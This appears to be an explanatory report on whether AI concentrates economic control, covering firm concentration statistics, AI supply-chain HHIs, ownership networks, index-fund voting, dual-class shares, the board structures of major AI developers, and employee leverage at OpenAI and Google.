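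## Do a few large firms produce more with fewer workers?

If AI lets the largest firms grow without hiring, their share of sales should rise while their share of jobs stays flat or falls. In the United States, both shares rose for decades before generative AI, so this effect would appear as a break from that pattern.

The two shares are another way of expressing revenue per employee:

share of sales / share of jobs = revenue per employee at the largest firms / revenue per employee in the whole industry

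Four firms with 40 percent of an industry's sales and 20 percent of its workers have twice the industry's average revenue per employee. If their share of sales rises to 50 percent and their share of jobs stays at 20 percent, the ratio of sales share to job share rises from 2 to 2.5. Outsourcing distorts this ratio just as it distorts revenue per employee.

The comparison also misses automation that affects every firm equally. If all the firms in an industry replaced half their staff with AI, both shares would stay the same. Total employment in the industry would show the change, so this indicator should be used alongside it.

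### A century of rising concentration

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) traces the size of American companies from 1918 to 2018. To estimate how much the top 1 percent of corporations held, it fits a curve to Internal Revenue Service tables that group corporations by size. Economists use the same method to estimate the incomes of the richest households.

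The top 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The top 0.1 percent's share rose from 47 to 88 percent. Sales are a better guide to output, because banks own a lot of assets relative to what they produce. The top 1 percent's share of sales rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018, or about a third of a percentage point a year. A rise at a similar pace after 2022 would therefore not be evidence that AI had changed anything.

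The increase came later in services than in manufacturing. In manufacturing, the top 1 percent's share of assets averaged 67 percent in the 1930s, 85 percent in the 1970s and 95 percent in the 2010s. In services, it averaged 46, 57 and 87 percent in the same decades.

Production has moved toward several thousand large companies more clearly than toward a handful of giants. The top 1 percent of US corporations grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. To check whether this growth affected their results, Kwon and colleagues also tracked the 5,000 largest businesses and found a similar trend. But they note that studies of only the 20 or so biggest companies tend to find weaker trends.

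The tax data probably also understate how far control has concentrated. Since 1954, a parent company and its subsidiary have been able to file as one business only if the parent owns at least 80 percent of the subsidiary. If the parent controls the subsidiary with 60 percent of its shares, the two count as separate businesses.

### Sales against jobs

The century-long series covers assets, sales and profits, but not jobs. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses the Economic Census, which collects sales and employment data from individual workplaces every five years. The paper divides six sectors, which account for about 80 percent of American jobs and output, into 676 narrow industries. For each industry, it calculates the four largest firms' shares of sales and jobs.

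The same economists gave the average sales shares in an earlier paper, *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (2017).

| Sector | First year | Four largest firms' share of sales, first year | Share in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1982 | 38% | 43% |
| Retail | 1982 | 15% | 30% |
| Wholesale | 1982 | 22% | 28% |
| Services | 1982 | 11% | 15% |
| Finance | 1992 | 24% | 35% |
| Utilities and transportation | 1992 | 29% | 37% |

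The largest firms' share of jobs also rose in all six sectors, but notably more slowly in finance, services and especially manufacturing. Economists call this pattern "scale without mass". Google and Facebook are the usual examples.

The paper's explanation is that a few highly productive "superstar" firms have taken sales from their rivals. Online price comparison, for instance, helps customers find the best supplier, and software costs a lot to write but little to copy. These firms spend a smaller part of revenue on wages, so their growth lowers labor's share of income.

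The gap between sales and jobs depends on how researchers measure it. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) extended the data to 2017 and used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The table converts its figures to the usual 10,000-point scale.

| Average HHI within industries | 1992 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, nationwide | 440 | 670 | +53% |
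| Jobs, nationwide | 250 | 420 | +68% |
| Sales, within a county | 4,120 | 4,460 | +8% |
| Jobs, within a county | 3,330 | 3,100 | −7% |

Nationwide, the sales index rose by more points than the jobs index (230 against 170), but the jobs index rose by a larger percentage. The 2023 paper also gives industries with many workers more weight when it averages the jobs index, while the 2020 paper weights both measures by sales. "Scale without mass" is therefore a less secure finding than the rise in concentration itself. By either measure, the leading firms' share of jobs was growing.

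### Are the biggest employers shrinking?

Other Census data show large firms employing a growing share of workers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022), large firms employed 41 percent of workers in 1978 and 48 percent in 2019. Their share of retail workers rose from 36 to 62 percent. In manufacturing, their share fell for most of the period.

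The article defines a large firm as one with at least 100 employees, which is probably a mistake. An official table for 2006, *Major Industries by NAICs Codes*, puts about 64 percent of private-sector jobs in firms of that size and 50 percent in firms with at least 500. The Census percentages therefore seem to describe larger firms than the article says. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact level.

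The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012), by contrast, found that each size class kept a stable share of employment from 1992 to 2009. One possible reason is that the Bureau groups workplaces by employer tax number, and a big company can have several. Its top class also starts at 1,000 employees, so jobs that moved from a company with 2,000 workers to one with 200,000 would not change the figures.

Large employers were still adding staff after the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small businesses contributed 55 percent of the total net job creation* (2024) attributes 53 percent of the 12.2 million net new jobs since early 2021 to small businesses, which leaves about 5.7 million for firms with 250 or more employees.

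In the fourth quarter of 2024, by contrast, firms with at least 1,000 employees accounted for just 0.4 percent of net job growth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Firm size percentage share of gross job gains and losses*. They accounted for about a fifth of both gross job gains and gross job losses, so the two nearly canceled out. A single quarter is weak evidence, but several years like it would lower these firms' share of jobs.

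Official data on sales will take much longer to show any effect of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau has published concentration tables from the 2022 Economic Census, but ChatGPT appeared only a month before that year ended. The next Economic Census covers 2027, and its detailed tables will probably take a few years. The jobs data are annual and somewhat newer. The Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) announced figures up to 2023.

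### National and local markets

Economists disagree about what rising concentration means, partly because national and local figures can move in opposite directions. If 100 towns of equal size each have one independent hardware store, every town has a monopoly, so the local HHI is 10,000, while the national HHI is only 100. If a chain then opens a store in every town and takes half the sales, the local HHI falls to 5,000 because customers now have a choice, but the national HHI rises to 2,525.

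Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found in 2021 that national concentration rose in much of the American economy between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. They also found that when a leading firm opened a new site, the local market usually became less concentrated.

The 2023 paper by Autor and colleagues confirms that jobs became more concentrated nationally and less concentrated within counties, but it finds that sales became more concentrated at both levels. Rossi-Hansberg and coauthors used a commercial database compiled from surveys and public accounts, and critics doubt its coverage of very small sites and very large firms. Autor and colleagues used the Economic Census, which covers all businesses with employees in its sectors, so their result for sales is probably more reliable.

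Local job concentration fell because employment shifted from manufacturing to services. Between 1992 and 2017, manufacturing's share of employment fell by 9.6 percentage points and services' share rose by 10.5 points. A county usually has many more restaurants and clinics than car plants, so this shift gave the average worker more possible employers in the same industry. If the industry mix had stayed as it was in 1992, local job concentration would have risen by 9 percent.

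National figures measure control over output better than local ones because the hardware chain's head office decides what to stock and whom to hire in all 100 towns, however many rivals it has in each. If every store has a single owner, the effective number of controllers falls from 100 to about four. But local job concentration affects employees' power to refuse an order, since a nurse with five hospitals nearby can threaten to leave more convincingly than a nurse with one.

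### Efficiency or market power?

Defining markets more narrowly can also reverse the trend. Akimitsu cites a 2026 paper in which Benkard and coauthors found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019 in markets defined as an antitrust court might define them. Census industries group businesses that do similar work but may not sell competing products. A large company that enters many small markets can make each of them more competitive while its share of the whole economy grows.

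Large firms have probably expanded more through new places and closely related products than by entering unrelated industries, though Amazon is an exception. Autor and colleagues' 2020 paper reports that the largest firm in an industry operated in an average of 13 other industries in 1982 and fewer than nine by 2012.

Another dispute is whether the leaders won their sales by being better or by keeping rivals out. Akimitsu cites an estimate by De Loecker and coauthors that the average markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent. This suggests growing market power, but the economist Chad Syverson warns that such estimates depend on strong assumptions about company accounts.

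The evidence for efficiency is at least as good. Autor and colleagues found in 2017 that the manufacturing industries that became most concentrated also had the fastest growth in productivity and in patents per worker. Higher prices can make workers look more productive, but they would not produce more patents. Kwon and colleagues found no long-term trend in profits as a share of sales. Tougher competition can also cause concentration by driving out the weakest firms, whose customers then go to the strongest.

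The cause of concentration matters for control mainly because it affects how long the leading firms stay ahead. A firm that doubles its market share puts twice as much output under the same management, whether it did so with a better product or by blocking competitors. But a firm that leads because of its product can lose to one with a still better product, which would put different people in charge, while barriers to entry keep the same people there. The HHI would be equally high in both cases.

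### Do firms that use AI pull ahead?

Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to favor large firms, partly because a trained model is cheap to copy and can improve with use, as Moggi also argued. These advantages belong mostly to companies that build AI. A small firm can rent the same model as a large one and pay only for what it uses. Zeytoon-Nejad also expects AI to encourage new businesses. Large firms that use AI may still benefit more than small ones if they have better data or can spread the cost of reorganizing their work over more sales.

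Evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that AI helped large firms grow without reducing their need for staff. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used employees' résumés to measure how many AI specialists American firms had hired. Firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment, by similar amounts. Most of this growth came from firms that were already large, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

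The growth came mainly from new products rather than lower labor costs. Babina and colleagues checked whether firms hired AI specialists because they were already successful by using firms' ties to universities that trained many of these specialists, and the results held. But the AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions, such as which customers would buy a product. It could not write software or answer most customer emails, so these results may be a poor guide to the effects of AI agents.

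*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), which covers a period ending in 2023, found that firms wanted fewer workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that higher productivity led the same firms to hire more people overall. The two effects largely canceled out. A firm's total employment can therefore stay level while the kinds of workers it depends on change.

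The Magnificent Seven technology companies fit the "fewer workers" pattern much better. Their revenue per employee rose by 41 percent in three years while their headcount barely grew. However, Nvidia and the cloud providers sell AI to everyone else, so much of their growth reflects demand for chips and computing. Their results don't show what happens to an insurer or a supermarket that uses AI.

### Concentration in the AI supply chain

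If many firms adopt AI successfully, they could all come to depend on a few suppliers. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for each step of the supply chain, using data as of July 2026. The last column below gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same HHI.

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
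| Chip design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | one firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1 (country) |

Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves out the group's squared share, so the true scores may be slightly higher. The paper has no HHI for AI chips themselves, but it reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, which alone contributes about 7,400 points.

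The market for AI models looks far less concentrated, but its HHI of about 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets customers switch between many companies' models. The figure leaves out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try alternatives. An HHI based on all spending could be considerably higher.

A supplier of a cheap but essential input has the most influence when it can stop deliveries. If a metal makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1 percent, but manufacturers can't make the chip without the metal. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The person who can cut off supplies in such a case is a government official, who would not appear in any list of company owners.

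A high HHI also doesn't mean that few people do the work. ASML has no competitor in its most advanced machines, yet it employs more than 40,000 people, many of them engineers who would be hard to replace.

### Counting firms and counting people

Unlike headcount, concentration figures show how much output falls under the same management. Converting them into a number of people requires knowing who controls each firm. The average HHI for sales was 670 in 2017, equivalent to about 15 equal firms, down from about 23 in 1992. If each of the 15 had a different sole owner, the effective number of controllers in such an industry would be 15. If one investor controlled five of them, it would be about six. If three equal partners ran each firm, it would be 45.

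The boundary of a firm can be misleading too. McDonald's has about 150,000 employees, but more than two million people work in its restaurants, most of them for franchisees. Business statistics generally count each franchisee as a separate firm, although McDonald's decides much of what franchisees sell and how they prepare it. Franchisees still hire their own staff and set their pay. Control of the chain is therefore more concentrated than it would be among independent firms, but less concentrated than it would be in a single firm.

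## Who holds the votes in large companies?

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of America's largest companies no longer controlled them. They examined the 200 largest companies outside banking. At AT&T, the Pennsylvania Railroad and U.S. Steel, the largest shareholder held less than 1 percent of the shares. Nobody with so few votes could defeat the board, and hundreds of thousands of small shareholders had no practical way to act together, so directors in effect chose their own successors. Berle and Means concluded that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 companies and 58 percent of the group's total assets.

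A share normally carries both voting rights and cash-flow rights (a share of the profits). Scattered shareholders had both, but their votes gave them little control. This separation of ownership and control was never universal. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer found in 1999 that only 36 percent of the largest listed companies in 27 rich economies had no shareholder with at least 20 percent of the votes. Families controlled 30 percent of the companies, and governments 18 percent.

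### Control through a chain of companies

Families often control companies in which they own only a small stake. Suppose a family owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of company C. The family elects A's board, A's board votes A's shares in B, and B's board votes B's shares in C, so the family decides who runs C. But if C pays out $100 of profit and each company passes on what it receives, B gets $51, A gets $26 and the family gets $13 (0.51³ ≈ 0.13). Other investors get the remaining $87 and can't win a simple majority vote at any level.

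A fourth company in the chain would cut the family's share of the profits to about 7 percent without weakening its control. A family often needs less than 51 percent to control a company, because many small shareholders never vote. Someone with 30 percent can win most votes if the other shares are spread among many small owners.

*The network of global corporate control*, a 2011 study by Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, traced chains of ownership around the world. It used a 2007 commercial database to identify 43,060 transnational companies, defined as those holding at least 10 percent of the shares of companies in more than one country. Only 5,675 of them were listed on a stock market. The study then followed ownership links down to every company these firms had a stake in and up to all their recorded shareholders. The resulting network had 600,508 companies, people and other owners, with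 just over a million links between them.

To get from ownership to control, the study needed a rule. Its main rule gives a shareholder with more than half of a company full control and gives the other shareholders none. Applied to the invented chain, this rule credits the family with all of C, while a rule that divides control in proportion to shares would credit it with 13 percent. The study then adds up the revenue that each holder controls, directly or through other companies:

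c_i = Σ C_ij v_j + Σ C_ij c_j

Here C_ij is holder i's control over company j, v_j is company j's revenue, and c_j is the revenue that j controls in other companies. If A, B and C each have revenue of $100 million, then B controls $100 million, A controls $200 million and the family controls $300 million. A company's own revenue doesn't count toward its score. Walmart scored zero because it owned no shares in other transnational companies, but Walton Enterprises, the holding company of Walmart's founding family, ranked 15th in the world.

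The formula overstates control when companies own shares in each other, because it counts the same control more than once. To avoid this, the researchers ignored any links that led back to the company whose score they were calculating.

The study found that 737 shareholders, or 0.6 percent of the total, held 80 percent of all the control. Revenue was much less concentrated, with the top 4.35 percent accounting for 80 percent of it. The rule for assigning control made little difference. Dividing control in proportion to shares gave 763 holders instead of 737, and a third rule, which favors a shareholder much larger than the others, gave 648.

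Many of the top holders also owned shares in each other. A group of 147 companies, three-quarters of them financial, held nearly 40 percent of the control and owned most of one another's shares. The study called this group a "super-entity" but acknowledged that nobody had shown the group acting as a bloc. Members could still go bankrupt, as Lehman Brothers, which ranked 34th, did in 2008.

These percentages are probably too high, because the formula can count the same revenue more than once. In the invented chain, the three companies have a combined $300 million of revenue, but the scores for B, A and the family add up to $600 million. *The architecture of power* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2019) removed this double counting within groups and extended the data to 2012. It found that a similar core of 101 to 150 holders could influence about 17 percent of company revenue worldwide. That figure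 is safer to quote than 40 percent, although the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers all the companies in the database and divides influence in proportion to shares.

### Do fund managers control anything?

Most of the top firms in the 2011 ranking were banks, insurers and fund managers, such as Barclays, Fidelity's parent company and State Street. Critics objected that these firms mostly hold shares for their clients and don't try to run the companies they invest in. If they are right, the ranking shows who manages the most money rather than who has control.

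Vitali and colleagues replied that a large shareholder can influence managers without voting against them, for example by offering its support in exchange for other business. They also cited evidence that some funds vote against managers fairly often. Fidelity backed governance proposals that management opposed only 33 percent of the time, but 11 other fund companies did so more than 60 percent of the time on average. Vitali and colleagues added that only 49 of the 737 top holders were mutual funds.

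The count of 49 is unconvincing because it covers only holders with the industry code for funds, and the companies that manage funds often have a different code. Capital Group, Fidelity's parent, State Street and Vanguard were all in the top ten under other codes. Depository Trust Company, which ranked 39th, is an even clearer problem because it holds American shares in its own name for banks and brokers, mainly for bookkeeping, and passes the votes on to them.

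The argument about informal influence is stronger, but it shows only that these firms could control companies if they wanted to. Glattfelder and Battiston acknowledge the same limit in their later index, which measures how much revenue a shareholder could influence, not whether it does so.

### The index funds

The debate now centers on BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500 and charges very low fees. The savers who invest in it receive the gains and bear the losses, but the fund manager normally votes the shares, as Common Wealth's *What's the Deal with Asset Management* explains. This is the separation Berle and Means described, but between savers and fund managers.

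BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held an average of 5.2 percent of each S&P 500 company in 1998 and 20.5 percent in 2017, according to *The Specter of the Giant Three*, a 2019 paper by Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst. Because many other shareholders don't vote, the three managers cast about 25 percent of the votes in 2017. Bebchuk and Hirst projected that this share could reach about 40 percent within two decades. John Coates of Harvard Law School warned in *The Problem of Twelve*, a 2018 paper he later turned into a book, that about a dozen people could soon have practical power over most listed American companies.

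Coates's warning is especially relevant here because he counts people rather than firms, but it is easy to read too much into it. A manager with 25 percent of the votes can decide a close contest but can't appoint a chief executive. The large index managers have been choosing between options that other people propose, rather than putting forward their own board candidates. In 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, started a contest for board seats that the big index managers would not have started themselves. The fund needed their votes, and it won three seats after they backed some of its candidates.

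Bebchuk and Hirst expect index managers to defer too much to company executives, because monitoring a company costs money while nearly all the benefit of improving it goes to the fund's investors and to rival funds that own the same shares. The three managers had fewer than 100 people working on voting and engagement, and each held shares in more than 10,000 companies. Bua, Dosi and colleagues (2026) add in *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* that managers earn fees on the total value of what they manage, so they care more about the whole market than about any one company. An index fund also can't credibly threaten to sell, since it has to hold whatever is in the index.

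If this is right, the growth of index funds leaves company managers about as free as they were in 1932. But their freedom would now depend on a few fund managers continuing to defer to them, rather than on millions of shareholders being unable to organize.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Common Ownership around the World* (2026), which covers 61,649 firms in 49 countries, found that common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in several companies, rose between 2005 and 2019. The American level was two to four times that of most other countries. Bua and colleagues found that asset managers held 40 percent of the shares in the top 15 percent of listed companies worldwide in 2025, up 22 percent since 2013.

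### Giving the votes back

Fund managers have started to pass some votes to their investors, partly because American politicians accused them of using other people's money to promote environmental and social causes. BlackRock began offering this to some institutional clients in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street followed with programs for individual savers. Investors usually pick a general policy, such as voting with the board or following a particular adviser, instead of voting on each question. Few eligible savers have taken part.

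Even if programs that let savers direct their fund's votes became popular, they might not help shareholders control companies. Spreading the votes among millions of savers would recreate the scattered shareholders that Berle and Means described, and managers could again benefit most. In 2025, ExxonMobil began a program that lets its individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board every year.

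Regulators have also discouraged fund managers from using their influence. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission said that large shareholders may have to file the longer disclosures required of activist investors if they pressure a company's management, for example by making their support for directors conditional on a policy change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting with companies while they reviewed the guidance.

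AI could reduce the number of people involved in shareholder votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside advisers for American shareholder votes and would analyze the votes with its own AI system. A small team relying on such a system could vote at thousands of companies, and whoever writes the system's instructions would have a lot of influence over the results.

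### Shares with extra votes

Some founders keep control by giving themselves shares with more votes. The usual arrangement has two classes of shares, with one vote for each share the public buys and ten for each share the founders keep. If ten-vote shares make up a fraction x of all shares, their portion of the votes is

10x / (1 + 9x)

If some of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, a person who owns just over 1/11 of the company (about 9.1 percent) can outvote everyone else combined, provided that person holds all the ten-vote shares.

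Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of Meta's roughly 342 million ten-vote shares. According to recent company filings, that gives him about 61 percent of the votes and 13.5 percent of the cash-flow rights, so the other shareholders could not remove him from the board even if they all voted to.

Supporters say these shares let founders plan for the long term, while critics say they make founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026). Both can be true. Several studies have found that companies with two classes of shares tend to do well when they are young and lose that advantage with age, possibly because a founder who was the best person to run a startup isn't always the best person to run it 20 years later, when nobody can make the founder leave.

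### Who can remove the head of an AI company?

The four companies below had very different rules in late 2026. The last column shows how much of the profits goes to the people or body in control.

| AI developer | Who chooses the board | Their share of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, chooses every director | 26% |
| Anthropic | a trust chooses four of seven directors, and the cofounders have a majority of the votes on the other three | none from their special shares |
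| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with slightly over half of the votes held by Larry Page and Sergey Brin | far less than half |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through its parent company, SpaceX | about 42% before SpaceX listed |

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the corporation after the restructuring, slightly more than the foundation, but its shares don't let it choose the board.

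The foundation has no shareholders, and its board fills its own vacancies. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, so in practice they supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that directors in this position will be "dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation itself also has a financial stake. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

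Two people on the foundation's board are more independent of the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, doesn't sit on the commercial board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends that board's meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

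The foundation has strong formal rights, but so did the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, before a staff revolt brought him back. OpenAI may soon have public shareholders as well. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In July it added the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards, ahead of a listing that could come in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). A listing alone would not give the new shareholders any say over who runs the company.

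Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors, and those four could together dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The cofounders hold 50.1 percent of the general votes, which lets them choose the other three directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. Other employees get a different special class of shares, with votes on only a few matters, and business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

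In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the board. Anthropic's trust is unusual because it is meant to represent the public rather than the founders or their heirs, though the cofounders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people's judgment is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also found nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires the company to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

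Anthropic's public offering closed on November 20, 2026. The company and some of its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $94 billion in total. Even voting together, the buyers and all other shareholders could not defeat the cofounders in a general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). How the seven cofounders settle their disagreements therefore matters more than how public shareholders vote.

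**Google DeepMind** has no separate trust or foundation. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect the whole Alphabet board if they vote together. Each has only about a quarter of the votes, so if they disagreed, either would need support from other shareholders.

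**xAI.** SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, after xAI had merged with the social network X. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) describes two classes of shares, one with one vote per share and the other with ten. Holders of the ten-vote shares can elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk holds most of that class's votes. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reports that when other insiders sell ten-vote shares, these convert to one-vote shares unless Musk is the buyer. His proportion of the ten-vote shares will therefore tend to grow as others sell.

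Published figures for Elon Musk's share of the votes in SpaceX differ, but all are far above the half he needs for control. He held 85.1 percent before the company listed, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX's *S-1/A* gives his expected share afterward as about 82.4 percent. In a protest letter covered by Fortune (2026), a group of public investment officials objected to his having 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity.

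SpaceX is the only one of the four companies where one person can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Doing so takes at least two people at Alphabet, a majority of the trustees at Anthropic, and a majority of the foundation's directors at OpenAI. Ordinary public shareholders don't have enough votes to replace the leadership at any of the four.

### What the ownership records show

Ownership data are best for listed American companies. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a company's voting shares must tell the SEC, and investment managers with at least $100 million of listed American shares must publish their holdings every quarter. Companies also list their largest shareholders before each annual meeting, and funds publish how they voted. Much less is available for private companies. For example, the full details of Anthropic's voting structure became public only after it applied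 to sell shares to the public.

These filings often trace ownership only as far as an institution. In *What we don't know about corporate ownership*, Pober tried to find the ultimate owners behind the ten largest shareholders of 500 multinationals. She succeeded for only 5.8 percent of 4,973 ownership chains. There may be a wealthy owner behind some of the rest, but probably not most of them. More than 80 percent of the shareholders were institutional investors, and a BlackRock index fund has millions of beneficiaries but no ultimate owner in the usual sense. To understand control, it would be more useful to know who decides how such a fund votes.

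Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, were supposed to fill this gap. Britain still publishes its register, but governments and courts elsewhere have restricted access. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened national registers to the general public, ruling that it violated people's privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, quickly closed theirs. EU legislation from 2024 gives access to journalists, campaign groups and others who can show a legitimate interest, but such limited access is a poor basis for compiling statistics on whole economies.

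The US Corporate Transparency Act would have required about 32 million companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only some foreign ones. Researchers lost less than one might expect from the number of companies exempted, because the law never gave the public access to the register. Still, the United States has the most important AI companies and no official list of who controls its private firms, and without one nobody can calculate the effective number of controllers for its economy.

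### Has ownership narrowed since AI spread?

Voting power in large companies was already concentrated before generative AI. Google went public in 2004 with a class of shares carrying ten votes each, and Facebook did the same in 2012. Bebchuk and Hirst's figures for index funds end in 2017. Common ownership had been rising internationally since at least 2005. Glattfelder and Battiston found that the most influential shareholders lost some influence in the 2008 financial crisis but then held steady, and that 70 of them stayed in the top group every year from 2007 to 2012.

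Asset managers have continued to gain shares since ChatGPT appeared, but AI is not needed to explain this. Savers were moving money into index funds long before then, mainly because the fees are low. A sudden jump after 2022 would be better evidence that AI had an effect, and the published studies don't show one.

AI has probably concentrated control more through the growth of companies that few people already controlled than through changes in voting rights. Meta's revenue grew more than fiftyfold between 2011 and 2025, and Zuckerberg held most of the votes throughout. He now controls a much larger share of the economy, though his percentage of the votes barely changed. If AI companies controlled by one, two or seven people grow faster than companies with scattered shareholders, control over output will narrow even if nobody's voting rights change, and statistics on voting rights alone won't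 show it.

Mergers can also narrow control, depending on who controlled the companies before. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk already controlled both, so the number of people in control hardly changed. A merger with Tesla would be different because Tesla's shares have one vote each and Musk has well under half of them, so other shareholders can still outvote him. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) says the company has been evaluating a combination with Tesla but gives no assurance that one will happen. It also shows that shares with ten votes each made up 39 percent of SpaceX's shares in October 2026, which works out to 87 percent of the votes. If Tesla's shareholders received ordinary SpaceX shares in exchange for theirs, they would probably lose the ability to outvote Musk.

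## Do fewer people take part in decisions inside firms?

Shareholders' votes determine who can give orders at the top of a company, but employees still carry out those orders and can block them if they act together or are hard to replace.

### The OpenAI letter

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. On Monday morning about 500 employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign, and by the afternoon more than 700 had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

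More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, according to the letter quoted in buzb.uz's *More Than 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit*. Other companies were also trying to hire them, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) names Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, among the recruiters. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company by hiring the staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a warning that OpenAI without these people would be "a shell of what it once was."

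The directors could legally have kept Altman out, but they gave in the next day. Altman returned, and three of the four directors left the board. Besides the letter, the directors faced pressure from Microsoft and other investors, who also wanted Altman back. The employees had money at stake too, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The employees did have a veto, but they used it against a board whose job was to supervise the chief executive.

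### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018). In a letter reproduced by the Software Ethics Casebook, employees asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology." Google finished the contract but did not renew it, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

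Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5 percent signed and roughly one in 7,000 left. Google could easily have replaced the dozen who left. The protest probably worked because it became public while Google was competing for scarce AI researchers, and because the contract was small. Google's staff could stop Google's work on Maven but not the program itself, and the Pentagon gave later work to other companies, including Palantir.

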